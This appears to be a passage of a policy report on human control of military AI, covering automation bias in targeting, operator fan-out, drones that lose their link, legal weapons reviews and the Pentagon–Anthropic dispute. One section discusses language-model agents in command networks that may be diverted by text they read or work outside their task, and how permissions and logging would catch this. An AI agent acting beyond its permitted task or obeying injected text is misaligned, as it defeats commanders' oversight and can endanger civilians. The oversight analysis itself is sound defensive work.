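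The Israeli army denied the press account. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, answers similar criticism by pointing to the army's standard procedures, which include steps to confirm that a target is military. Written procedures do not show what analysts did in practice. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, judge that the account of decisions within seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. None of these sources reports how often analysts caught errors. If the later reporting is right, the most important human decision was where to set the acceptable score, and an analyst who followed the rules could still have approved many wrong names.

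The Israeli experiment does not settle the dispute. The same reader suggests that soldiers who know researchers are watching may take more care than they would in a war. An officer may also think much less about the hundredth name of a shift than about a single strike presented with a collateral damage estimate.

The 2026 strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, belongs among these cases only if there is evidence about that particular strike. The US campaign used Maven widely, but that does not establish that any AI system nominated the school, or what a reviewer saw if one did. A wrong database entry or a stray weapon can also destroy a school.

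### The argument against late override

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is least reliable when people most want one, which is when the stakes are highest, time is short, information is incomplete and nobody can undo a mistake.

In Santoro's example, a report connects a threat with a white van, and a soldier who then sees a white van has to judge it by its movements, timing and distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers could build them into a model. Otherwise, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is no basis for a decision to kill. He extends the argument to new situations, where a person with seconds to decide may do no better than a model that has never seen anything like them.

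He concludes that leaders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and build that balance into the system. Operators would still monitor the system for signs of general failure, such as unusual patterns of engagement, but would not question its choice of each target while under fire.

The Patriot accidents and Holbrook's experiments support part of this argument, namely that a person with a few seconds and no evidence beyond the machine's is a poor final safeguard. Leaders also have to choose the balance between the two kinds of error, rather than leave that choice to a tired junior soldier.

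However, the dilemma leaves out cues that are regular but missing from the training data because engineers did not know where the system would be used. For example, everyone in a district may know that white vans deliver bread at five in the morning. A local analyst could use that fact on the first day, while engineers would need to learn of it, collect examples and retrain the model. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that some human judgment cannot be turned into rules, but the reply to Santoro does not depend on that stronger claim.

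A designer who sets the balance in advance faces the same uncertainty. A threshold that produces one wrong box in three on one road produces nearly three in four on another, and the designer does not know which road the brigade will watch. Monitoring for general failure does not fully solve this, because the number of boxes may look normal while most of them are wrong. Somebody has to check at least some individual cases to find out, though not necessarily under fire.

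### Time, independent evidence and training

The time available for review depends on the target. Operators have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but a building has usually stood for years. Even the fast US campaign against Iran, at about 340 targets a day, would have left time for review. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take about 57 hours of work a day, which seven or eight analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. Fully investigating each one would take many more people, and analysts would also have to review nominations that never led to a strike. But much of the time pressure in a planned campaign comes from staffing and pace, which commanders can change.

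Experiments have not yet shown how much each extra minute helps. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched to the adviser's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often. But those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Extra time is also little help to an analyst who can only replay the same video obscured by dust.

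Independent evidence probably matters more. Wood and Rebera imagine an identification system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. Review works here because the video shows whether the person is armed. If a system like Lavender scored the same person as a likely militant because of phone records, a video of them buying vegetables would neither confirm nor refute the score. The reviewer would need a separate source, such as someone who knows the neighbourhood.

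Review is also useful partly because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain that a model learns statistical patterns and not causes, so it can assign high confidence to errors that look absurd to a person. If a detector draws a box round a haystack, an analyst will quickly reject it. But the analyst has much the same difficulty as the detector with plausible errors, such as a box round a farmer's pickup that resembles the militia's.

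Indirect evidence suggests that training may help people resist wrong advice. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, and experienced radiologists resisted it better than inexperienced ones, but neither study assigned people to training at random. Warnings can also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI gave wrong recommendations on certain tissue samples, and participants later classified similar samples without it. Participants who had been warned adopted less of the AI's bias. However, the experiment did not involve choosing targets, and Holbrook's robot had also warned people that it could be wrong, apparently to little effect.

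Better interfaces may be easier to provide than experienced analysts. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which people relied less on an AI's wrong recommendations when the interface made them think first, for example by delaying the recommendation or showing it only on request. More detail about the inputs removed the Israeli soldiers' distrust of the targeting system. That detail is useful if the system's nomination is right, but an explanation can also make a wrong nomination more convincing. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

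An army could test these remedies on the invented detector with boxes it already knows to be right or wrong. One group of analysts could judge the video before the box appears, another could see the box at once, and a third could receive a second camera angle. The army could then compare *c* and *f* across the groups. These rates are harder to measure in service because nobody knows the true answers in advance.

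Even a good catch rate cannot make up for an unlimited number of nominations. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. If 17% of approvals were wrong, 100 approvals a year would include 17 errors, while 50 a day would include about 3,100 a year. Shereshevsky's own concern is the correct approvals. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often shown restraint partly because they could not find or strike every target. A reviewer who checks only whether each nomination is correct will not restore that restraint, so someone else has to decide how many lawful targets are worth attacking.

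## Fitting the human role to different military settings

Having an analyst spend a minute examining a box is useful only if there is time to do so, the video reaches the analyst, and someone can still call off the action that follows. These conditions usually hold in an intelligence cell, but none of them holds for a drone that has lost its radio link. The eight fields of a role specification therefore need different entries in different settings.

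### Five facts about a setting

A person's ability to intervene while a system is working depends on how much time there is to decide and how reliable the link that carries the decision is. The harm that can follow if nobody intervenes depends on how many civilians are present and how easily a mistake can be reversed. A commander can base limits set in advance on evidence if conditions are similar to those in which the system was tested, but otherwise has to guess.

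| Setting | Time to decide | Link | Civilians | Can people undo a mistake? | Similarity to tested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Hours or days | Good | Affected only if somebody acts on the report | Yes, until then | Changes with each new region or language |
| Headquarters targeting | Minutes to days | Good | Often near the target | Until launch | Better for buildings than for new enemy tactics |
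| Air and counter-drone defence | Seconds to minutes | Usually good at short range | Below the interception, or in aircraft | Rarely | Good until the attacker changes drones |
| Drones that lose their link | None after the loss | None | May arrive after the operator's last look | No | Depends on the target and terrain |
| Language-model agents | Seconds to hours | Good inside the network | Far away, but affected by orders | Drafts yes, orders often not | Poor, because users keep inventing tasks |

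These are typical entries, and a commander can sometimes offset an unfavourable one with a favourable one. For example, a weapon without a link may be acceptable against a tank in an empty training area. If all five facts are unfavourable, people will not have real control however they are arranged, and the commander should use something else.

The usual labels, "in the loop" and "on the loop", hide these differences. Wood and Rebera point out that a person in either role may still be unable to intervene, for example because the machine acts too fast or has flown out of range. They also suggest treating human judgment as a finite resource, which is a good reason not to require the same approval everywhere.

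### Intelligence analysis

An intelligence analyst can do more than accept or reject an output. If software flags a new missile battery, the analyst can look at last month's images, ask a colleague or wait for the next satellite pass. In this setting, the analyst can reach the conclusion themselves and use the software's output as one source.

Software can also check a person's conclusions. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a programme at IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. REASON is meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions to help them improve their findings and arguments. An analyst who works this way forms a view before seeing the software's output and, unlike the participants in Holbrook's experiments, can go back to the evidence. This should weaken automation bias.

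The main difficulty is that a tool may fail in a new region without any visible sign. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that rates the mood of social media posts and is tuned to a single dialect of Arabic. Using it to judge social movements across the Middle East would be risky. Someone who speaks the local dialect could find the errors by reading a sample of posts, but a second analyst who doesn't speak it would add little.

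A mistake in analysis can be reversed only until someone acts on it. For example, an analyst might mark a building as "possible barracks" in a background report, and a year later a targeting tool might retrieve the entry without the word "possible". The software that produced the report hasn't changed, but its output now supports an irreversible decision. Each entry should therefore keep its date, degree of certainty and original purpose, and a person should check it again before anyone uses it to choose a target.

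### Headquarters targeting and the April 2026 doctrine

A headquarters planning a strike on a building can usually wait for another photograph, but armies buy software partly to save time. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from an outside researcher, cites estimates that tools could cut target search and analysis from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. In its observations on the report, the ICRC points to US Army guidance that recognises "tactical patience", meaning deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

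The ICRC also warns about software that merges several steps into one output. Staff may previously have identified an object, judged its importance, chosen a weapon and estimated the damage in separate steps. If a single tool does all four, the officer can only approve or refuse the finished plan. An officer who trusts the identification but doubts the damage estimate needs to be able to send back just the estimate.

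The ICRC adds that relying on a single tool's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources. A useful human role here is therefore to compare the recommendation with a source the tool did not use. Some targeting experts hope software can help with this too, for example by automatically comparing recommendations with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review, according to a Bloomberg report on US doctrine carried by NDTV. Such a check would be most useful for buildings whose use has changed since analysts last examined them.

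The Bloomberg report concerns joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

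Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, because one describes a possible future and the other describes current practice. The official's statement also leaves open which decisions count as critical.

The doctrine also uses "in the loop" more narrowly than is common. In common usage, an officer who must approve a strike is in the loop even if software proposed it. If the software may proceed unless the officer objects, the officer is on the loop. The phrase "human monitoring" suggests the second arrangement.

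Whether it is acceptable for software to start an action while a person monitors it depends on the action. Software could reasonably send a surveillance drone back for a second look, because the headquarters loses little if the flight was unnecessary. A missile launch is different because the monitor has to notice a mistake before the missile leaves. The phrase "AI initiates actions" covers both cases, so a commander applying the doctrine would need a list of actions that software may start alone.

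The written rules may change again. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy.

### How many machines one person can monitor

Monitoring is attractive partly because one person can watch several machines. *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian-language Dnes.bg article that relays Business Insider, reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way for its smaller forces to stand up to Russia, because each operator would have fewer decisions to make and could perhaps run more systems at once.

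Researchers call the number of robots that one person can run the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active without help and how long each interaction takes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, interaction time (IT) is how much attention it then needs, and wait time (WT) is how long it waits for that attention. Suppose each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time for six others, for a total of seven. If each drone also waits 20 seconds for attention, it takes up 40 seconds, and the operator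 can handle only four.

Even without any waiting, seven drones would be too many, because at 20 seconds each they fill the whole 140-second cycle and the operator never rests. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep the operator busy for 80 of every 140 seconds, or 57%.

The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent, that the operator deals with one at a time, and that someone has defined acceptable performance. It also uses average times. The result is intended as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Jamming would break the assumption of independence, because every drone in the area may need help at the same moment. The wait time (WT) also grows as drones are added, so a value measured with four drones should not be used to justify giving one operator ten.

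Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each participant used one of four versions of the planning software, and waiting lowered the calculated limit by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. Most of the waiting happened because participants had not noticed that a drone needed them. Waiting for this reason averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queuing while the participant dealt with another.

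In the most automated version, the software armed and fired weapons when its rules allowed, and the participant had 30 seconds to veto each action. This is close to the arrangement in the new doctrine, and the limit still fell by 36%. In another version, the software recommended changes to the schedule, and participants became so absorbed in perfecting it that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the evidence for ranking the versions is weak. The finding that people overlook a waiting machine is more convincing, because it appeared even when the software did most of the work.

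Uncertain conditions make it harder to estimate the limit on how many robots an operator can manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common models, which do not make this distinction, overestimated how many robots people could manage. The further the operator's belief is from the robot's real ability, the further the team falls below the limit. An operator whose drones have just moved from farmland to forest may well misjudge how long they can be left alone.

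More recent measurements show how much the number of drones one person can handle depends on how often they need help. *FleetScape* (2026) used pilot studies to choose fleet sizes for an experiment with inspection drones. Each drone needed an intervention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds. If every intervention were a manual takeover, one person could handle about seven drones. If jamming meant that each drone needed a takeover every 80 seconds, the figure would fall to two. The experiment used fleets of 5, 10 and 15, partly because other interventions were shorter, but an army facing jammers should base its fleet sizes on the time manual takeovers require.

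### Air and counter-drone defence

Air defence crews can't reduce the pressure by slowing down, because the attacker sets the pace. Until recently, Ukraine dealt with Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones largely by having people fly small interceptors into them. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* reports that Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, about 240 a day, and that interception rates peaked at around 95%. Russia then moved to jet-powered versions that outpace the interceptors. An air force spokesman said there were five times as many of these in July as in June.

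A change to faster drones affects the time available to decide as well as the hardware. Suppose a radar detects a drone 15 kilometres from a power station, and an interceptor needs 90 seconds to reach it. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drone would arrive in five minutes, leaving the crew three and a half minutes to identify it and decide. At 450 kilometres an hour, it would arrive in two minutes, leaving 30 seconds. A crew that could approve each interception of slower drones may be unable to do so when several faster ones arrive together.

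People then have to make most of the decision beforehand. They can choose the zone where automated interceptors may operate and the heights and speeds that count as a threat, and they can close the zone whenever an airliner is due. They can still approve each interception of a slow object, because slow objects leave time for a check and are more likely to be balloons or light aircraft. During an attack, a supervisor can watch for signs that the whole system has gone wrong, such as tracking objects where no drones have been reported, and stop it.

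Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes missile defences that can respond automatically once every subsystem shows a green signal. He notes that this speeds up the response but creates risks if something happens that the designers did not foresee. A green light for the radar and the launcher shows that both are ready, but not that the approaching object is hostile. The display should show the system's readiness separately from the assessment of whether the object is hostile.

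Switching off every automated defence whenever conditions are unfamiliar could also get people killed. On 20 August 2026, drones that reached Kyiv in daylight killed two people, after an overnight bombardment had killed 15. When a new kind of drone appears, it is better to narrow the zone and the list of permitted targets while testers measure the system's performance against it. Reusing approvals from other bases under the counter-drone memo should not replace that step.

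### Drones that lose their link

With target lock, a Ukrainian operator marks an object and the drone's software follows it if jamming cuts the connection. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says machine vision lets a drone store an image of the target and stay locked on even if the target moves. The military advantage is clear. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian pilot says his unit could not have hit one tank without the additional guidance.

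Other drones leave more of the decision to software, so the useful distinction is what the person last chose.

| What the person chooses | Reported example | What software decides |
|---|---|---|
| One object | Target lock | How to keep following it |
| One target for several drones | Swarmer's software | Which drone attacks first, and when |
| One site | The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | The exact object to hit there |
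| An area | Ukrainian drones sent to a target grid | The route inside the grid and the target |

In *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, an officer whose unit has used Swarmer more than 100 times describes the human role as setting the target and leaving the rest to the drones. For the last row of the table, Euromaidan Press cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that operators fly the drones at first and onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once the drones reach a designated grid.

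Accounts of the Hornet attack drone differ. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, lists it among the drones that use target lock. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can select its target independently. Both may be right if the drone has several modes, so a commander has to specify which mode to use as well as which drone.

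Zhluktenko also says that all systems in current use keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. This seems true of most of them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. But there are exceptions, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. It also cites Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, on recent tests of a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea.

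What a person can do in this setting depends on how long the drone flies alone. Suppose a drone travels at 25 metres a second and loses its link 500 metres from a marked truck. It will arrive in 20 seconds, during which a bus at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres. An operator who has just seen 300 metres of empty road on either side of the truck can be fairly confident that no bus will be beside it. If the link fails five kilometres away, the flight takes 200 seconds, and a bus could reach the truck from almost three kilometres away. The operator can make a reasonable decision in the first case but not in the second, even though the software is the same. A commander could allow target lock on roads with traffic only for the last 500 metres, and require the drone to turn away if it loses the link earlier.

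A person who chooses only the area of an attack has to rely on facts about it that will stay true without anyone watching. Those facts were favourable in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine reported that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, with warheads set to go off when they detected their targets. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft. Parked military aircraft are large and distinctive, and they stand on bases where planners can expect few civilians. A similar drone would need much tighter limits in a town.

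The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was the opposite case. Operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, picked the aim point. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites a New York Times investigation. The account rests on Ukrainian officers and experts, and on the team that examined the wreckage. If the account is right, the immediate cause of the crash was that the drone did not fly round the building, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented it. The people who chose a petrol station in a city had already accepted a high risk to civilians, and nobody could correct the approach without a link to the drone.

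An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary. He says that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and threaten its own side or civilians, so he favours having an operator guide it to the target's area first. The drone would then start searching for a target in a place that a person had chosen, although the operator might no longer be able to see it.

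### Language-model agents in command networks

An agent in a command network can influence who fires a weapon even if it never fires one itself. Scherrenburg describes AI systems that could route messages to the right recipients, put urgent ones first and translate between allies. If such a system gives low priority to a report that families have moved into a building, an officer may approve a strike on the building without seeing the report. Requiring the officer's approval does not help, because the system gave the report low priority earlier, without a human decision.

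The Pentagon plans a much larger role for these tools. When it announced its network of agents in June 2026, Cameron Stanley said that commanders would get better information sooner and that human judgment would remain central whenever they choose targets, NDTV reports. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's AI tools on classified networks and in operations against Iran, but the two got into a dispute over the limits of such use. Anthropic insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. This warning deserves some weight because a supplier has little commercial reason to describe its own product as unreliable.

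Checking only the final decision is a weak safeguard for an agent that works in many steps. Suppose it takes 20 steps to prepare a recommendation and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 18% of its recommendations will contain at least one error. An officer who sees only the final recommendation can't tell which step went wrong. But if the officer had to spend 15 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take five minutes per recommendation and the agent would lose much of its speed advantage.

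A workable compromise is to sort the steps by what they can change. The agent could search files and write drafts alone, because a person can discard a draft. It would have to stop for the officer's approval before sending a message to another headquarters, changing a shared map or giving a command to a drone. If only two of the 20 steps need approval, the officer can spend longer on each decision. The draft should link every important claim to its source so that the officer can also check the steps that needed no approval.

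Access permissions, as well as instructions, should limit what an agent can do. A language model may misread an order to stay within a task, or text it reads may divert it. If engineers give the agent an account without permission to command drones, the network will block any such command the model generates. Logging each blocked command and alerting a person to it would show that the agent has started to work outside its task.

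Users can also exceed a system's limits. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands directly to vehicles. They warn that operators will probably use such systems for untested tasks unless there are clear boundaries around the tested ones. An interface that feels like a human companion makes this more tempting. A staff officer who has received 50 good summaries from an agent may ask it to rank targets, which nobody has tested it to do. The role specification should therefore list tasks, and a new task should need approval even if the software stays the same.

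The fan-out formula is a poor guide to how many agents one person can supervise, because agents pass their results to one another. If one agent reports a friendly unit on the wrong side of a river, the agents that plan routes and propose targets may all use that position. The supervisor then faces several errors at once, and they look consistent with each other because they share a cause.

### Moving the detector from an empty border to a city

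The hypothetical vehicle detector shows what can happen when an armed force moves a system to a new setting without changing the human role. The force first uses it to monitor dry farmland along a closed border, where 40 vehicles pass in an hour, 30 of them military. The detector usually marks 90% of military vehicles correctly and 5% of other vehicles wrongly, so it draws an average of 27 correct boxes and half a wrong one in that hour. One analyst can spend a minute checking each box and still have time to spare.

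The brigade then moves to a city, where 3,000 vehicles pass in an hour and 30 of them are military. Even if the two error rates stay the same, the detector correctly draws boxes around 27 military vehicles and mistakenly draws them around about 149 civilian ones.

| Fact (invented) | Empty border | City | Effect on the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Vehicles stay in view for ten minutes | They disappear behind buildings after 40 seconds | The analyst can't ask for another pass |
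| Link | Clear view of the drone | Buildings interrupt the video | Boxes lapse or rest on old pictures |
| Civilians | 10 vehicles an hour | 2,970 vehicles an hour | Most boxes are wrong |
| Reversibility | The officer can wait for the next vehicle | A strike would hit homes and shops | A late correction is worth little |
| Similarity to tests | Mostly dry farmland in training | No city streets in the tests | Nobody knows the real error rates |

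Review by a single analyst fails first. At about 176 boxes an hour, the analyst would have just over 20 seconds for each, barely enough to watch the 20-second clip. Under the one-minute rule, most boxes would lapse. If the brigade dropped the rule, the log would still show a human decision for every box.

Four analysts could keep up, since each may check 45 boxes an hour, but adding staff would solve only the time problem. If the analysts caught 60% of wrong boxes and mistakenly rejected 5% of correct ones, they would send the officer about 85 boxes an hour, of which 59 (70%) would show civilian vehicles, compared with less than 1% at the border. To match the border's rate, they would have to catch about 99.9% of wrong boxes. The officer's role therefore fails too, because an accepted box no longer means that the vehicle is probably military.

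The detector's role specification permits its use only while the brigade is on dry farmland, so moving elsewhere requires a new approval before anyone accepts a box. Gradual changes are easier to miss. For example, displaced families might settle near the border while the fields and weather look the same. The specification should therefore include triggers the analyst can count, such as more than 100 civilian vehicles in an hour or vehicles that regularly leave the picture within a minute. Waiting until the analyst is overloaded would be too late, because the detector would reach 45 boxes an hour with about 360 civilian vehicles on the road, and by then 40% of its boxes would be wrong.

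A new approval would need labelled video from the city, passes over local ambulances and a measured catch rate for analysts working at the expected pace. Until that evidence exists, the brigade could use the detector to search recorded video for places worth a closer look. It would then be a tool for intelligence analysis, where a wrong box would waste a few minutes of someone's time. The brigade would have to prevent such a box from reaching the officer informally, for example through an analyst's phone call. If the search turned up what looked like a tank, a colleague who had not seen the box could examine the plain video and a second source before anyone treated it as a target.

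## Who is responsible for which decision

Before the hypothetical brigade can use its detector in the city, an official has to approve the move. The official relies on the people who wrote the requirement, chose the images and ran the tests, perhaps years earlier and in other organisations. Many people therefore share responsibility for a single strike, and most of them decided without information that someone could obtain later.

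### Nine decisions and their handovers

For the detector, responsibility might divide like this.

| Person | Decision | Knowledge needed | Uncertainty handed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement owner | What the detector is for | The task and the likely opponent | A guess about the country, season and enemy |
| Data supplier | Which images to collect and how to label them | Which conditions the images cover | Gaps, such as snow filmed on only two mornings |
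| Developer | When the detector draws a box | How errors change with the threshold | Error rates that hold only for similar images |
| Tester | Which conditions to test, and how often | The sensor, the enemy, the place and the users | Weak bounds for some conditions and none for others |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the expected use is lawful, and within which limits | The law, and how the system behaves in that use | Whether commanders will keep to the limits |
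| Approving official | Which uses the evidence supports | Test results, legal limits and the analysts' catch rate | A list of conditions that may not fit the next war |
| Commander | Whether to use the detector here and today | Today's conditions, and whether they are on the list | Whatever changes during the shift |
| Operator | Whether to accept this box | What the video shows, and how often the detector is wrong | An accepted box that may still be wrong |
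| Maintainer | When to repair, update or withdraw the detector | Faults, and changes since the last test | A new version, which goes back to the tester |

A warning can get lost at any of these handovers. Suppose each person passes on nine warnings in ten. A data supplier's warning about snow goes through six handovers before it reaches the analyst, so it has a 53% chance of arriving. If the commander can read the data coverage record directly, one handover replaces five.

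Each known gap also needs an owner. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the September 2026 counter-drone memo assigns every approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and an escalation route. An army could treat missing evidence the same way, for example by making one official responsible for getting flights over snow before December. The maintainer's role is especially easy to leave unassigned. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten officials in the October 2026 GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI project after deployment.

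### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

A machine learning system's error rates can change with the first snowfall, whereas the facts a reviewer needs about an artillery shell change little from one country to another. A reviewer who has seen results only from dry farmland can draw conclusions only about dry farmland, and should state that limit in the review. The reviewer also has to specify which later changes would require another review, because engineers may retrain the model every few weeks.

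A state might not conduct a legal review of the detector. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, so a state could decide to include the detector. A state that reads the duty narrowly could exclude it because a detector carries no explosive.

The counter-drone memo sets a target of ten days for legal reviews of weapons. It does not require extensive review of systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors. Ten days may be enough to read a complete file on a familiar kind of laser, but it is too short to arrange new trials. The ten days start only when the reviewer has received the required information, so the effect of the deadline depends largely on who decides what information is required. If the reviewer can insist on test results for local conditions, the deadline does little harm.

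### Directive 3000.09

Some American weapons need a further review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development starts. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and the operational test office advises these officials.

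The two approvals come at sensible points. At the first, planners can only guess where the weapon will be used, but they can still change its design cheaply. By the second, they should have test results. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, although Congress now requires notice of each waiver.

The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It sets requirements, and some systems are exempt from them. The exemptions include:

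- cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines
- munitions without guidance, or that an operator steers by hand
- systems that are not weapons.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, must follow the design rules but normally do not need the senior review. The same applies to some supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

As a result, the directive requires a senior review for a drone that searches an area and picks one tank, but none for software that nominates hundreds of targets a day for people to approve. This difference makes sense if the people approving the nominations catch most of the errors. In the experiments described earlier they sometimes did, but the directive exempts everything that is not a weapon whether they do or not.

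Outsiders cannot easily check how well the procedure works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress gets more information, since the law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue one and requires an annual review after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. This is only weak evidence that the text is unchanged, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Congress should hear of any change,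 because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the new version may contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, which they could not do with a drone that has no radio link. Robust means that a system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Engineers should aim for that, but they cannot demonstrate it for conditions that nobody has thought to test. The present rule requires a new review when a weapon's environment or targets change substantially, and it would be a mistake to relax that rule because a developer has described a system as robust.

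### Britain's named officers

Britain's policy is broader. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers all the ministry's use of AI, including software that is not part of a weapon. A British version of the detector would therefore fall within the policy from the start. Each main defence organisation has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles. One principle requires that humans be clearly responsible for a system's results, with defined means of control throughout its life.

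Naming a responsible officer lets people know whom to ask when a system does not fit any existing procedure. For example, an agent that summarises reports would need no review under Directive 3000.09, but a British officer would still be responsible for how the organisation uses it.

An officer who oversees every AI project in an army cannot know, for example, that one detector's images of snow came from only two flights. If there are several hundred projects, the officer will mostly see summaries written by the project teams. Britain therefore still needs someone lower down who knows the system and has the authority to stop its use. The senior officer can make sure that each project has such a person.

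### Contracts, and the dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also influence the human role through its terms of sale. The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed such terms in 2026. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic sued after Hegseth moved to declare it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems.

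The Pentagon's argument about authority is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a supplier's policies if the supplier may change them, and the danger is greater if the supplier can switch off a model that troops are using.

Part of Anthropic's argument is that the developer may know of failures the buyer has never seen, and that a use can be lawful in principle even though the model is too unreliable for it. "Any lawful use" is also a loose limit for autonomous weapons, because no treaty specifically bans them and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

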